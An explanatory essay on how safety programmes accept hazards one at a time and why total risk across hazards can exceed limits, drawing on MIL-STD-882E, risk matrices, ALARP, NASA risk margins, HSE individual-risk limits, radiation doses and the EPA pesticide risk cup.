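# Accepting hazards one at a time and limiting their total risk

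## How safety programmes accept hazards one at a time

System safety is the branch of engineering that looks for ways a machine, a plant or a piece of software could hurt people, and tries to deal with them before anyone gets hurt. Its basic unit is the hazard, a condition or behaviour of a system that can lead to harm. Engineers in a safety programme record every hazard they find in a hazard log. For each hazard, they note the safeguards they credit with preventing or reducing the harm, the risk that remains, and the person who accepted that risk.

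The hazard log lists hazards separately, but people aboard the aircraft or living near the plant are exposed to all of them together. Each hazard can therefore be judged acceptable while the system's total risk is higher than anyone would have agreed to. How serious this problem is depends mostly on how the risks add up and whether the hazards are as separate as a list makes them look. Rocket ranges and nuclear regulators have worked on it for decades, and AI developers now face it too.

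Residual risk is the risk a hazard still poses once its safeguards are in place. Individual risk is the chance that one specified person comes to harm in a given period, and collective risk is the expected number of people harmed across a whole population. If a ferry exposes each of 10,000 passengers to a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, the individual risk is 0.000001 and the collective risk is 0.01 deaths per year. Some writers use "societal risk" for collective risk, as does the glossary *Definitions*, which treats both individual and collective risk as expected harm. Total risk is the combined risk from all of a system's hazards, over a stated population and period.

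### From first entry to second score

The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E, describes the procedure in unusual detail. Suppose a navy is buying a patrol boat with a large lithium battery below deck (the boat and its numbers are invented). An engineer checking the charging circuit notices that a failed sensor could let the battery overheat and start a fire in a compartment where people work. She enters the hazard in the log, which the standard calls the hazard tracking system. A full entry records the cause, the accident that could follow, the hardware and software versions concerned, the safeguards, how they are checked and who is responsible for action. It also records who accepted the risk, when they did so and where the signed document is, but those fields stay empty for now.

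Next she scores the hazard, starting with its severity. 882E has four severity classes, and a hazard belongs to a class if it meets any one of that class's criteria. Besides the two kinds of loss below, the standard has a scale for environmental damage.

| Severity class | Death, injury or illness | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
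| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or harm that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
| Marginal (3) | At least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | No lost work day | Under $100,000 |

A fire could kill someone, so the battery hazard is Catastrophic. It would stay in the same class even if the fire could kill the whole crew, because the scale has no higher class.

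Then comes probability. A risk matrix is a table that turns a severity class and a probability class into a risk level, and this is the one in 882E, with its example numerical bands:

| Probability level | Example band | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
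| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in 1,000,000 to under 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated (F), is for hazards that no longer exist. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a hazard to that level.

The numerical bands are guidance from an appendix. The mandatory text mostly defines the probability levels in words (a Remote accident is "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item"), though it adds that Improbable generally means less than one in a million. The programme also has to choose the unit for the probability, such as the life of one boat, a flight hour, a missile firing or a year of service, because the figure is meaningless without one.

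Suppose the engineer first estimates one fatal fire per 500 boats over their service lives. That is Occasional, so the code is 1C and the risk is High. She then works through 882E's safeguards in order of preference: removing the hazard by choosing another design, altering the design, adding engineered devices, adding warnings, and relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The navy rejects a safer battery as too heavy. The builder puts fire barriers between the cells and adds an automatic cut-off to the charger, tests both, and records the results. The new estimate is one fatal fire per 50,000 boats. That is Remote, so the code becomes 1D and the risk Serious.

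The risk has fallen a hundredfold, but the entry has moved down only one row. The risk would need to fall more than another twentyfold to reach Medium. A different hazard with a probability fifty times higher, just under one in 1,000, would get the same code, 1D. The codes are good enough for deciding who should review a hazard, but they omit much of the information needed to add up the risks later.

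Entries for software hazards contain even less information. The Department of Defense considers the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. 882E therefore classes software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how severe the accident could be, and the class determines how much analysis and testing the programme must do. An appendix gives example criteria that set the risk level by counting the barriers that remain after a software defect. The risk is Serious if only one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent a catastrophic accident, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. These criteria produce no probability that could be added to those of other hazards, and the count is reliable only if the barriers are in fact independent.

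### Who signs

The last step is acceptance, and here the level decides the rank of the signatory. Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a conference talk on the standard's acceptance rules, set out the authorities under the department's instruction of the time. The programme manager accepts Low and Medium risks. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious ones. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the senior procurement official of a military service. For Serious and High risks a representative of the users must also formally concur. The battery fire at 1D therefore goes one rank above the programme manager. (An amendment to the standard, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is now the current issue. Its scope, as AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* reproduces it, refers to the department's 5000 series of instructions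 for the acceptance authorities.)

Risk at any of these levels can be accepted. 882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so even a High risk is acceptable once the right person signs for it. Someone must sign before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, and the signature covers only a given configuration and use of the system. A sea trial with half the safeguards fitted may therefore need its own acceptance. If an accident later shows that the risk was higher than the log recorded, someone must sign again at the new level. The alternative would be to ground the fleet, which, as Gill noted, the people who need it generally will not agree to. She advised the signatories to insist on a deadline for the repair, and on warnings and procedures in the meantime.

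This emphasis on timing also changed the vocabulary. In a companion talk, Gill compared 882E with the previous edition, in which the authority accepted "residual mishap risk". 882E drops the word "residual" and has an initial risk (the first assessment), a target risk (what the manager hopes to reach) and an event risk (the risk in a particular configuration during a particular test or deployment). The older word remains in the glossary of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *System Safety Handbook* (2000), which describes acceptable risk as the residual risk that remains after controls and is presented to management for acceptance.

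### How low is low enough

A signatory needs some test of whether the programme has done enough. Under 882E, a programme that cannot eliminate a risk should reduce it to the lowest acceptable level "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". British practice uses a stricter test, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a duty-holder must adopt a safeguard unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Defence Equipment and Support, which buys equipment for the UK armed forces, requires its projects to reduce residual risks to this level, according to its *System Safety Risk Management* (2019).

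The formula comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains it with two extreme cases in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people clearly is not. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and inspectors settle the great majority of them by comparison with recognised good practice.

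ALARP tests whether the next safeguard is worth adding. It does not limit the risk that remains, and HSE treats how much risk is tolerable as a separate question. HSE also allows a greater disproportion between a safeguard's cost and its benefit when the starting risk is larger. An assessor who considers each hazard alone starts from a small risk every time, and may therefore reject a safeguard that the system's total risk would have justified.

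### Why programmes work entry by entry

Accepting hazards one at a time has practical advantages and is not mainly a mistake. Each hazard's entry can have an owner, and 882E's fuller version of the log requires a named person and organisation for each. An entry can also have a testable safeguard. An engineer can show on a bench that the charger cuts out at the right temperature, but no bench test exists for the total risk of a patrol boat. Because the log keeps every change to an entry along with the signed acceptance, an investigator can find out years later who knew what, and when.

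Programmes also analyse hazards piece by piece. Subcontractors analyse their own subsystems, design changes affect a few hazards at a time, and new hazards appear after the system enters service. A programme can handle each of these by adding or revising individual hazard entries, whereas it would have to reopen an approval of the total risk each time.

P. L. Clemens, writing on subjective risk assessment, observed that many system safety techniques produce line-item inventories of hazards, and that the risks in such an inventory add up to roughly the total risk of the system because the hazards tend to be independent. Independence is a large assumption, but where it holds and the entries contain actual numbers, a safety programme could add up the risks it has listed.

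### Whether anyone has to sign for the total

Suppose a patrol boat's hazard log lists sixty hazards that could each kill someone, each with a probability just under one in a million. Each is rated Medium, so the programme manager may accept all sixty. A single hazard with their combined probability would be rated Serious and go to the programme executive officer, but no rule in the 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E requires the manager to refer the sixty as a set to a higher authority.

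The mandatory part of that text contains no step for adding risks and no definition of total risk, though several passages come close. Under two optional tasks, the contractor writes an assessment report before a test, before the next contract phase or at the end of the contract. The report summarises the risks "for each identified hazard" and states whether the system is ready to proceed. That statement covers the whole system but doesn't require a figure for its total risk. Another task, the system hazard analysis, has the contractor look for common-cause failures and for interactions between subsystems that could create a hazard or raise a risk. This is valuable, but its output is more entries for the log. A diagram in an appendix shows hardware, software and operators feeding into a box marked "System Risk", but gives no method for combining them.

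The health hazard analysis comes closest to assessing total risk. Evaluators there should consider "the total health impact of all stressors" on an operator or maintainer, including how agents reinforce each other. So the department's own standard addresses the combined effect of exposures on one person, at least for hazards such as noise, vibration and chemicals. But this task is also optional, and is required only if the contract names it.

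882E could be revised. Hales (2023) described an effort to identify its "gaps and failures", and DeLuca later described a joint-service group responsible for reviewing and updating its requirements. Neither is evidence that total risk is being considered.

It is less clear whether the related industry standard, GEIA-STD-0010A, calls for summing risk across hazards. The standard, SAE's *Standard Best Practices for System Safety Program Development and Execution*, recommends in its scope statement that programmes reduce "mishap risk" to a level as low as reasonably practicable and that the appropriate authority accept it. The customer may add its own acceptance criteria, so it could write a limit on total risk into the contract. The first edition, GEIA's *Best Practices for System Safety Program Development and Execution* (2008), has five elements: programme initiation, hazard identification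 and tracking, risk assessment, risk reduction and risk acceptance. None is specifically about summing, but risk assessment could well include it, so the headings are weak evidence either way.

Some programmes also require an official to sign for the whole system. Dayton Aerospace, describing US Air Force practice under the previous edition of the military standard, says that the programme manager's chain of authority handles the risks of individual hazards, while a separate airworthiness authority certifies the whole aircraft. The authority issues the certificate only after the programme has completed the required acceptances. This gives one official a view of the entire aircraft, which is an improvement on sixty unconnected signatures, but the certificate does not set a limit on the total risk.

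Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) has projects consider their risks together as well as individually, so that they can determine the total risk from all causes. In *Safety Risk Matrices*, the MOD also warns against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a quantitative risk target. To follow both pieces of advice, a project needs to estimate a frequency, as well as assign a risk code, for every hazard it includes in the total.

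## How many small risks add up

Suppose a project's hazard log lists 200 hazards, each with an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident in any given year (the figures are illustrative). Each hazard alone would cause an accident about once every 10,000 years, but all 200 together would cause an expected 0.02 accidents a year, or one every 50 years on average.

That total is the same whether or not the hazards are independent, because the expected number of accidents is the sum of the separate probabilities. Over 10,000 years of operation, each hazard causes one accident on average, so 200 hazards cause an average of 200. The accidents could be spread over the centuries or all happen in one year, but the average is the same.

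The chance of at least one accident in a given year depends on how often the hazards strike in the same year. With 200 hazards that each have a 0.01% chance of causing an accident in a given year, the chance is 2% if no two ever strike in the same year. If the hazards are independent, the chance that none causes an accident is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98.02%, which leaves about a 1.98% chance of at least one. This is slightly below 2% because some accidents fall in the same year. If the hazards always strike together, the chance is only 0.01%, but all 200 accidents happen in the same year.

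Years with an accident can never outnumber the accidents themselves. The chance of at least one accident is therefore never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as Boole's inequality after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole:

P(at least one accident) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The chance of an accident also cannot be lower than that of the most likely single hazard. Here the upper limit is 2% and the lower limit is 0.01%, and the chance can fall anywhere in that range depending on how the hazards are related. Suppose that one year in a hundred has an exceptionally severe winter, that each hazard has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident in such a year, and that none can do so in any other year. Each hazard's overall probability is still 1 in 10,000, but the accidents now tend to happen in the same years.

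| Relation between the hazards | Chance of any accident in a year | Average number of accidents in a year that has any | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 2% | 1 | 0.02 |
| Independent | 1.98% | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Only in severe winters | 0.87% | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| Always all together | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |

The bottom row has the lowest chance of an accident, but its 200 simultaneous accidents could overwhelm every rescue service in reach. The expected number of accidents is the same in every row, so a manager who looked only at that number would miss the difference. Whether the chance of an accident or the expected number matters more depends on whether the operator could cope with several accidents at once.

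A project can use Boole's inequality without knowing how the hazards depend on one another. The sum of the risks never understates the chance of an accident, and for small independent risks it overstates it very little (2% instead of 1.98%). The sum is less useful when the risks are large. If each of the 200 hazards had a probability of 1 in 100, the sum would be 2, which cannot be a probability, while the true chance under independence would be about 87%. The sum also becomes less accurate over long periods. Over 30 years, the original 200 hazards have an expected 0.6 accidents, but if they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 45%.

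When engineers add the probabilities of separate hazards, each probability must include accidents that another hazard sets off, such as a fire that spreads to a fuel tank. If they estimated the probability of a tank accident as though the fire could not happen, the sum will be too low. A sum of expected deaths can overstate the collective risk, because two hazards that would kill the same technician on the same day cause only one death.

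### Why risk codes do not add

If MIL-STD-882E's example probability bands are applied to one year of service, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is Remote. If each of the 200 hazards could kill someone, each is coded 1D and rated Serious. Their combined probability of 0.02 falls in the Probable band, where a single lethal hazard would be rated High.

A reviewer needs the probability estimates, not just the risk codes, to work out the total risk. The Remote band runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000, so 200 entries coded 1D could sum to as little as 0.0002, which is still Remote, or to almost 0.2, which is Frequent. A cautious reviewer could assume that every hazard is at the top of its band and add the probabilities. By Boole's inequality, the result would be a valid upper bound, but in this example it would be ten times the actual sum.

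The levels are also ordinal, meaning they rank risks without fixing the distances between them. Serious is above Medium, but no number of Medium risks officially equals one Serious risk. The levels also don't always rank risks by expected loss. On 882E's money scale, a $10 million loss with a probability of 2 in a million is Serious, although its expected loss is only $20. A $90,000 loss with a probability of 9 in 1,000 is Low, although its expected loss is $810. A buyer may have good reason to want a senior official to look at the $10 million risk, but it adds far less to the total expected loss than the $90,000 one.

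The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox wrote the best-known critique of such tables, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, although little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions. According to a summary by the consultant Talbot (2018), Cox found that users can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Cox also studied when a ranking by matrix agrees with a ranking by calculated risk, the subject of Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009). *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells his example from the military standard MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of 882E, in which the matrix puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

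In a reply to Cox and other critics, Talbot accepts most of this criticism but thinks many readers take it too far. He compares the critics' work to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which does not reflect how people use the drug. He thinks their findings hold within their scope but that a poorly defined matrix, studied apart from its inputs, is a bad guide to results in practice. He also says matrices keep workshops on track and direct attention to the highest risks. That is a reasonable defence of using matrices to set priorities, but it does not help with totals, because even a well-run workshop loses the numbers if it records only the codes.

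### Averages, best guesses and worst cases

Recording a number for each hazard solves this problem only if it is the right kind of number. Engineers are usually unsure of a hazard's probability, and may write down their best guess, a cautious high estimate, or an average over all the values they think possible.

Suppose the engineers think each of the 200 hazards has a 90% chance of having a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of having a probability of 91 in 100,000. The mean is 0.9 × 1 plus 0.1 × 91, or 10 in 100,000, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the original example. The median, the value with half the likelihood on either side, is only 1 in 100,000. The 95th percentile, which the true value has at most a 5% chance of exceeding, is 91 in 100,000.

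The means add up to 0.02 accidents a year, which is also the mean of the total. The medians, which are the engineers' best guesses, add up to 0.002. If the engineers' errors are independent, about 20 of the 200 hazards will have the higher probability, and those 20 account for most of the risk. The median of the total is then about 0.02, so the sum of the best guesses is too low by a factor of ten. The 95th percentiles add up to 0.182, but the 95th percentile of the total is only about 0.026, because all 200 estimates are very unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

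The result changes if the errors are shared, perhaps because every estimate came from the same unreliable table of failure rates. Then the 200 probabilities are either all low or all high, and the total has a 90% chance of being 0.002 and a 10% chance of being 0.182. The medians and percentiles now add correctly. But people running a project rarely know how far their errors are shared, and the means add in every case. A log that someone will later total should therefore record a mean for each hazard and how uncertain that estimate is.

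### Risks missing from the sum

A sum over the hazard log also leaves out every hazard that nobody has listed, and gives too little weight to those the engineers have underestimated. NASA has names for both problems. An unknown risk is one that nobody has identified. An underappreciated risk is one that engineers have identified but rated as less likely or less severe than it is. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a webinar on risk management, includes both kinds in "aggregate risk", the accumulated effect of all relevant scenarios on the chance of missing a performance target. (It uses "individual risk" for a single scenario, and not for the danger to one person.)

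To find out how much risk such estimates miss, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett compared estimates with experience in several industries in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. For the Space Shuttle they used a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which NASA calls a probabilistic risk assessment. This is a model that lists accident sequences, estimates their frequencies and adds them. Other analysts had applied the Shuttle's most recent model to its earlier flights, using what engineers had learned from the loss of Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues estimated what the model would have shown without that knowledge.

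For the first flight, the estimated chance of losing the crew is about 1 in 12 with hindsight and about 1 in 42 without it. Just before the Challenger accident, the risk estimated with hindsight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times as high. Actual forecasts from the period varied far more. In 1982, one company used engineering judgement to estimate a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, another analyst who relied more on data estimated about 1 in 35.

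Both accidents came from hazards that were at least partly known. Engineers knew before Challenger that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold, and before Columbia that foam from the external tank could damage the orbiter. A more complete hazard log would not have helped much, because the engineers had underestimated both hazards, largely because earlier flights had gone well.

Nuclear reactors show a similar gap. The first full-scale PSA of commercial reactors, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, predicted one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2012, three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) had occurred in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000. That is four times the predicted rate, and the rate over the first 4,000 reactor-years was ten times the prediction. But three accidents are thin evidence, and the forecast was for American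 reactors, while the worldwide record includes a Soviet design. Benjamin and colleagues classed only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting only known risks, the rate was one per 15,080 reactor-years, close to the study's prediction.

They turned these comparisons, along with the launch records of older rockets, into guidelines for a new system:

| Total risk as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Historical basis |
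|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 125 operations of the same or an equivalent system, with the risk no longer falling | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta and Soyuz/Molniya after 125 flights |
| About 2 | Little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule, no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety first and an inclusive management | Shuttle, had the post-Columbia improvements been in place from the start |
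| About 5 | Significant time pressure and new technology, with cost or schedule at least equal to safety and a hierarchical management | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure, with cost or schedule well ahead of safety and technology well beyond past experience | Soyuz/Molniya, first 75 flights |

Benjamin and colleagues consider a multiple of five typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience. To use it, a programme first sets a threshold, the highest total risk it will tolerate when the system enters service. It then reserves part of that threshold for unknown and underappreciated risks, and the known risks must fit into the rest. If the threshold is 0.02 accidents a year and the multiple is five, the known risks may total only 0.004. The 200 hazards add up to 0.02, which equals the threshold but is five times the amount allowed for known risks.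 The engineers would have to reduce the hazards to an average of 1 in 50,000 each.

This was a change for NASA, which routinely required reserves for mass, cost and schedule but had encouraged PSAs without requiring a margin on the result. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel questioned the lack of a margin in its 2014 report, warning that the actual risk of the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule could be significantly higher than the calculated risk, especially on early flights.

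The margin can shrink as experience with a system grows. Across the rockets and the Shuttle, the total chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers corrected each unexpected fault after it appeared. Flying often does not justify a smaller margin if a programme doesn't make these corrections.

Benjamin and colleagues offer the multiples as a rough indication of size, not as a rule for every application, and most of the data come from spaceflight. The multiples also require a full PSA whose results agree with experience of similar systems. Multiplying the sum of an incomplete hazard log by five would not meet that condition.

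Any fixed multiple of the known risk can also understate the total if fixes reduce only known risks. Benjamin and colleagues justify using a multiple on the grounds that many safety measures reduce known and unknown risks together. After Columbia, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the inspections could also reveal damage from small meteoroids and debris. But Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a fix aimed at one known scenario lacks this wider benefit, and working entry by entry can produce many such fixes. Suppose the 200 hazards contribute 0.02 accidents a year and risks missing from the sum contribute another 0.08. If narrow fixes cut the known part to 0.002, multiplying by five gives a total of 0.01, while the true total is still 0.082.

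## Limits on one person's total exposure

Regulators can also limit the total risk to any one person. Every hazard that could harm that person counts towards the limit, whichever hazard log lists it, and each new hazard uses up part of what remains. The number of people exposed does not affect this limit, whereas collective limits, such as those for rocket launches, become harder to meet as more people are exposed.

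One person's risk from a hazard depends on how often accidents happen, how much of the time the person is exposed, and how likely an accident is to kill someone who is exposed. Suppose a valve at a chemical plant releases toxic gas once every 200 years on average. A technician is near the valve for a quarter of the time, and a release would kill one in five of the people nearby. Her annual risk of death from the valve is 1/200 × 1/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 4,000. A colleague who spends half as much time near the valve has half the risk, or 1 in 8,000.

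### Britain's limits and where they came from

HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

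The upper limits are based on the idea that, in fairness, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so a large benefit to other people cannot justify exceeding the limits. HSE also reports the common complaint that such limits lead assessors to assume unrealistic worst cases and can result in far too expensive safeguards. It treats its own figures as guidelines and accepts that emergency crews may exceed them for a short time while saving lives.

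The worker's limit is older than the 2001 document. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), HSE based the limit of 1 in 1,000 on the risks that workers already ran. This was roughly the highest risk that any substantial group of UK workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher one. HSE then made the public's limit ten times stricter, partly because workers, unlike the public, have some choice about the risks they run. That made the public's limit about equal to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

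A miner's risk of dying at work covers roof falls, explosions, machinery and every other hazard underground. An assessor who compares the risk from one hazard with the limit of 1 in 1,000 is therefore comparing part of a person's risk with a figure based on the whole.

Few industries come near the limit on average. In 1999/2000, according to HSE, the annual death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,438 in construction. But a few people can face a much greater risk than the average for their industry. After the public inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C nuclear station, the inspector, Michael Barnes, suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to workers at a plant. HSE rejected this as a standard of tolerability because a plant's average depends on whether the calculation includes temporary staff, contractors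 and people who never work with radiation.

### The hypothetical person

HSE usually assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who is assumed to have a fixed relation to the hazard. For a chemical that harms people after long exposure, this might be a healthy worker who is exposed to it for exactly forty hours a week. For a factory's neighbours, it might be a child who never leaves the nearest house.

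A regulator assesses a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure because assessing every real person separately would take too much work, and because it often has to decide before anybody has moved in or started the job. The fixed pattern also stops an employer from claiming that a hazard is minor because each worker stays only briefly before a replacement arrives. HSE still expects a check on the real people, who may need more protection than the hypothetical one.

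Assessing a single hazard may require several hypothetical people. For a nuclear site, HSE gives three examples: a child always at home in the nearest dwelling, someone who eats as much of the most affected local food as is plausible, and someone who stays at the worst spot throughout an accidental release. Each receives the highest realistic dose by one route. But a real child could live in the nearest house, eat the local food and be at home during the accident. If the assessor only checks each hypothetical person against the limit, that child's risks from the three routes are never added together.

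In its nuclear document, HSE added together the risks from normal operation and from accidents. It estimated that normal operation exposed people near a plant to an average risk of no more than about 1 in a million a year, and that the risk from accidents was rather less than 1 in a million. HSE concluded that most neighbours would face a total risk at or near 1 in a million, while a handful might face one slightly above 1 in 100,000, its benchmark for new nuclear stations.

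### Six passes and one failure

Suppose the technician at the chemical plant faces six hazards: the gas valve, a pressure vessel, a flammable solvent, high-voltage equipment, work on ladders and lorries in the yard. Each gives her a 1 in 4,000 chance of death per year. Six engineers each assess one hazard and pass it because its risk is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Her total risk is 6/4,000, or 1 in 667, one and a half times the limit. If the risks stayed the same for a forty-year career, she would have about a 5.8% chance of dying at work, compared with about 3.9% at the limit and about 1% if she faced only one of the hazards. The plant could bring her risk down to 1 in 1,000 by eliminating any two hazards or by cutting the risk from all six by a third. A limit on the total lets the plant choose the cheaper way, but it must still make any further reductions that are reasonably practicable.

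In *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, the risk consultants Nicholls and Smith (2020) define individual risk as a person's total risk from every hazard they are exposed to. They point out that the published limits are maximums for that total. They say they often see assessors mistakenly apply these limits in layer of protection analysis, a method that studies one accident scenario at a time and counts the safeguards against it, but a single scenario needs a smaller target.

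How much smaller depends on how many other scenarios threaten the same people. Nicholls and Smith cite targets by Stanley and colleagues that assume ten scenarios. Dividing the worker's limit by ten would allow each hazard 1 in 10,000, and all six of the technician's hazards would fail. Dividing by six, the actual number, would allow each one 1 in 6,000, and they would still all fail. Assuming ten is safer when nobody has counted, but it is a guess. If a person faces thirty hazards, each could pass its check while the total risk is three times the limit.

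HSE tells its inspectors that companies should consider the "full picture" rather than assess hazards in isolation, or one period or location at a time. But Nicholls and Smith warn that calculating someone's whole risk can take more work than a decision warrants. They would often use a target for the single scenario, or require a certain number of independent safeguards. That seems sensible for choosing a valve, but it doesn't show whether the technician's total risk is tolerable, so someone at the plant still has to add up her risks at some point.

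The technician's total risk also affects how much the plant should spend on safeguards. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, says that when risk is at the upper limit, a safeguard's cost may have to be at least ten times its benefit before it counts as grossly disproportionate. Near the broadly acceptable level, the multiple may be as low as one or two. Suppose the plant has eliminated two hazards, so the technician's total is exactly 1 in 1,000, and a new guard would remove a third hazard for twenty years. The guard would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths, which is worth £5,000 at the £1 million per death that HSE used in 2001. An inspector who looks only at this hazard, at 1 in 4,000, might settle on a multiple of three and let the plant refuse any guard costing over £15,000. But the technician's total risk is at the upper limit, where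 the multiple is at least ten, so the plant should be willing to spend at least £50,000.

However, HSE usually adds up only the risks from a single site. Its nuclear document applies the public's limit of 1 in 10,000 to the risk from any single large plant. A person living between two such plants could face a risk of 1 in 10,000 from each, or 1 in 5,000 in total, without either plant exceeding the limit.

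### Radiation doses

Radiation protection limits total exposure by setting a dose limit for each person and a lower dose constraint for each source. The limit is the most a person may receive in a year from all regulated sources together. The constraint is a ceiling on the dose that one source is expected to give the people it affects most. Operators and regulators use it at the planning stage.

Radiation doses are easier to add than most risks because they have a common unit, the millisievert (mSv), which accounts for the type of radiation and the parts of the body it reaches. Regulators assume that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, even at low doses. HSE estimated that 100 mSv adds about 5 in 1,000 to a person's chance of fatal cancer, so each millisievert adds about 1 in 20,000, whether it comes from a reactor or a hospital's waste pipe.

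The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, issued its current general recommendations in 2007. The UK figures come from the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, except for the constraints, which come from environmental permitting law in England and Wales.

| Annual dose | International recommendation | UK rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for a worker | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one year | 20 mSv, with a five-year average allowed in special cases |
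| Limit for a member of the public | 1 mSv | 1 mSv |
| Constraint for one source of public exposure | Below 1 mSv, and no more than about 0.3 mSv for waste disposal | 0.3 mSv from a new source, and 0.5 mSv from the discharges of a whole site |

If three new sources each expose the same person to their full constraint of 0.3 mSv, the total is 0.9 mSv, which is within the 1 mSv limit. A fourth would raise it to 1.2 mSv. The constraint therefore keeps the total within the limit as long as few sources overlap. This is usually the case, because the person most exposed to one site is seldom also the most exposed to three others. Regulators still have to check the total where sites are close together.

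The legal limits used to be much higher. When HSE revised its nuclear document in 1992, they were 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public, although official guidance already held workers to about 20 mSv and the departments that authorised discharges worked to a long-term average of 1 mSv for the public. The government also required any waste disposal site to keep the risk to any member of the public within the equivalent of 0.1 mSv a year. That was a tenth of the long-term average, so the government was already allowing a single source only a small share of a person's permitted exposure.

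Even the dose limit leaves out some of a person's radiation exposure, namely natural background radiation and doses from their own medical care, either of which can exceed 1 mSv in a year. It also leaves out every hazard other than radiation. HSE estimated that a worker who receives 20 mSv every year runs a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year from radiation alone, which is already the maximum tolerable risk for a worker. If he also climbs ladders and works near lorries, his total risk is higher. HSE acknowledged that radiation workers face some of these ordinary risks too, but thought this was partly offset because a cancer caused by radiation usually comes decades later than a fall would.

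### The pesticide risk cup

American pesticide law sets a single allowance for all the sources of exposure it covers, with no fixed share for each. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must consider a person's combined exposure to a pesticide from food, drinking water and use around the home. The law excludes exposure at work. The allowance, which the EPA calls a "risk cup", is the dose the agency considers safe. The agency usually calculates it by dividing a dose from animal tests by safety factors, including an extra factor of ten for children unless reliable data support a different one.

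Each approved use fills part of the cup. Suppose residues on apples take up 30% of a pesticide's cup, drinking water 20% and flea treatments 40%. A manufacturer that wants approval for grapes, which would take another 15%, must first reduce or give up an existing use. Sharing the cup wastes less room than giving each use a fixed share, since one important use can take most of the cup if there are few others. But approval for one use may then depend on how much exposure comes from unrelated uses, such as flea treatments.

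The law also covers combined exposure to pesticides that harm the body in the same way, which the EPA calls a common mechanism of toxicity. Organophosphates, a large family of insecticides, all block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves need to stop a signal. If a child eats residues of three organophosphates, each at 40% of its own exposure limit, every one would pass alone, but the combined exposure may equal 120% of the limit.

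The chemicals differ greatly in strength, so the EPA could not just add up the milligrams. It compared how strongly each one inhibits the enzyme in rats' brains and converted every exposure into an equivalent dose of one member of the family, methamidophos:

total exposure = (potency₁ × dose₁) + (potency₂ × dose₂) + … + (potencyₙ × doseₙ)

A chemical half as potent as methamidophos is counted at half its actual dose. The EPA then compared the total of these adjusted doses with the dose that reduces the enzyme's activity in the rats by 10%, and generally looked for a total at least 100 times smaller.

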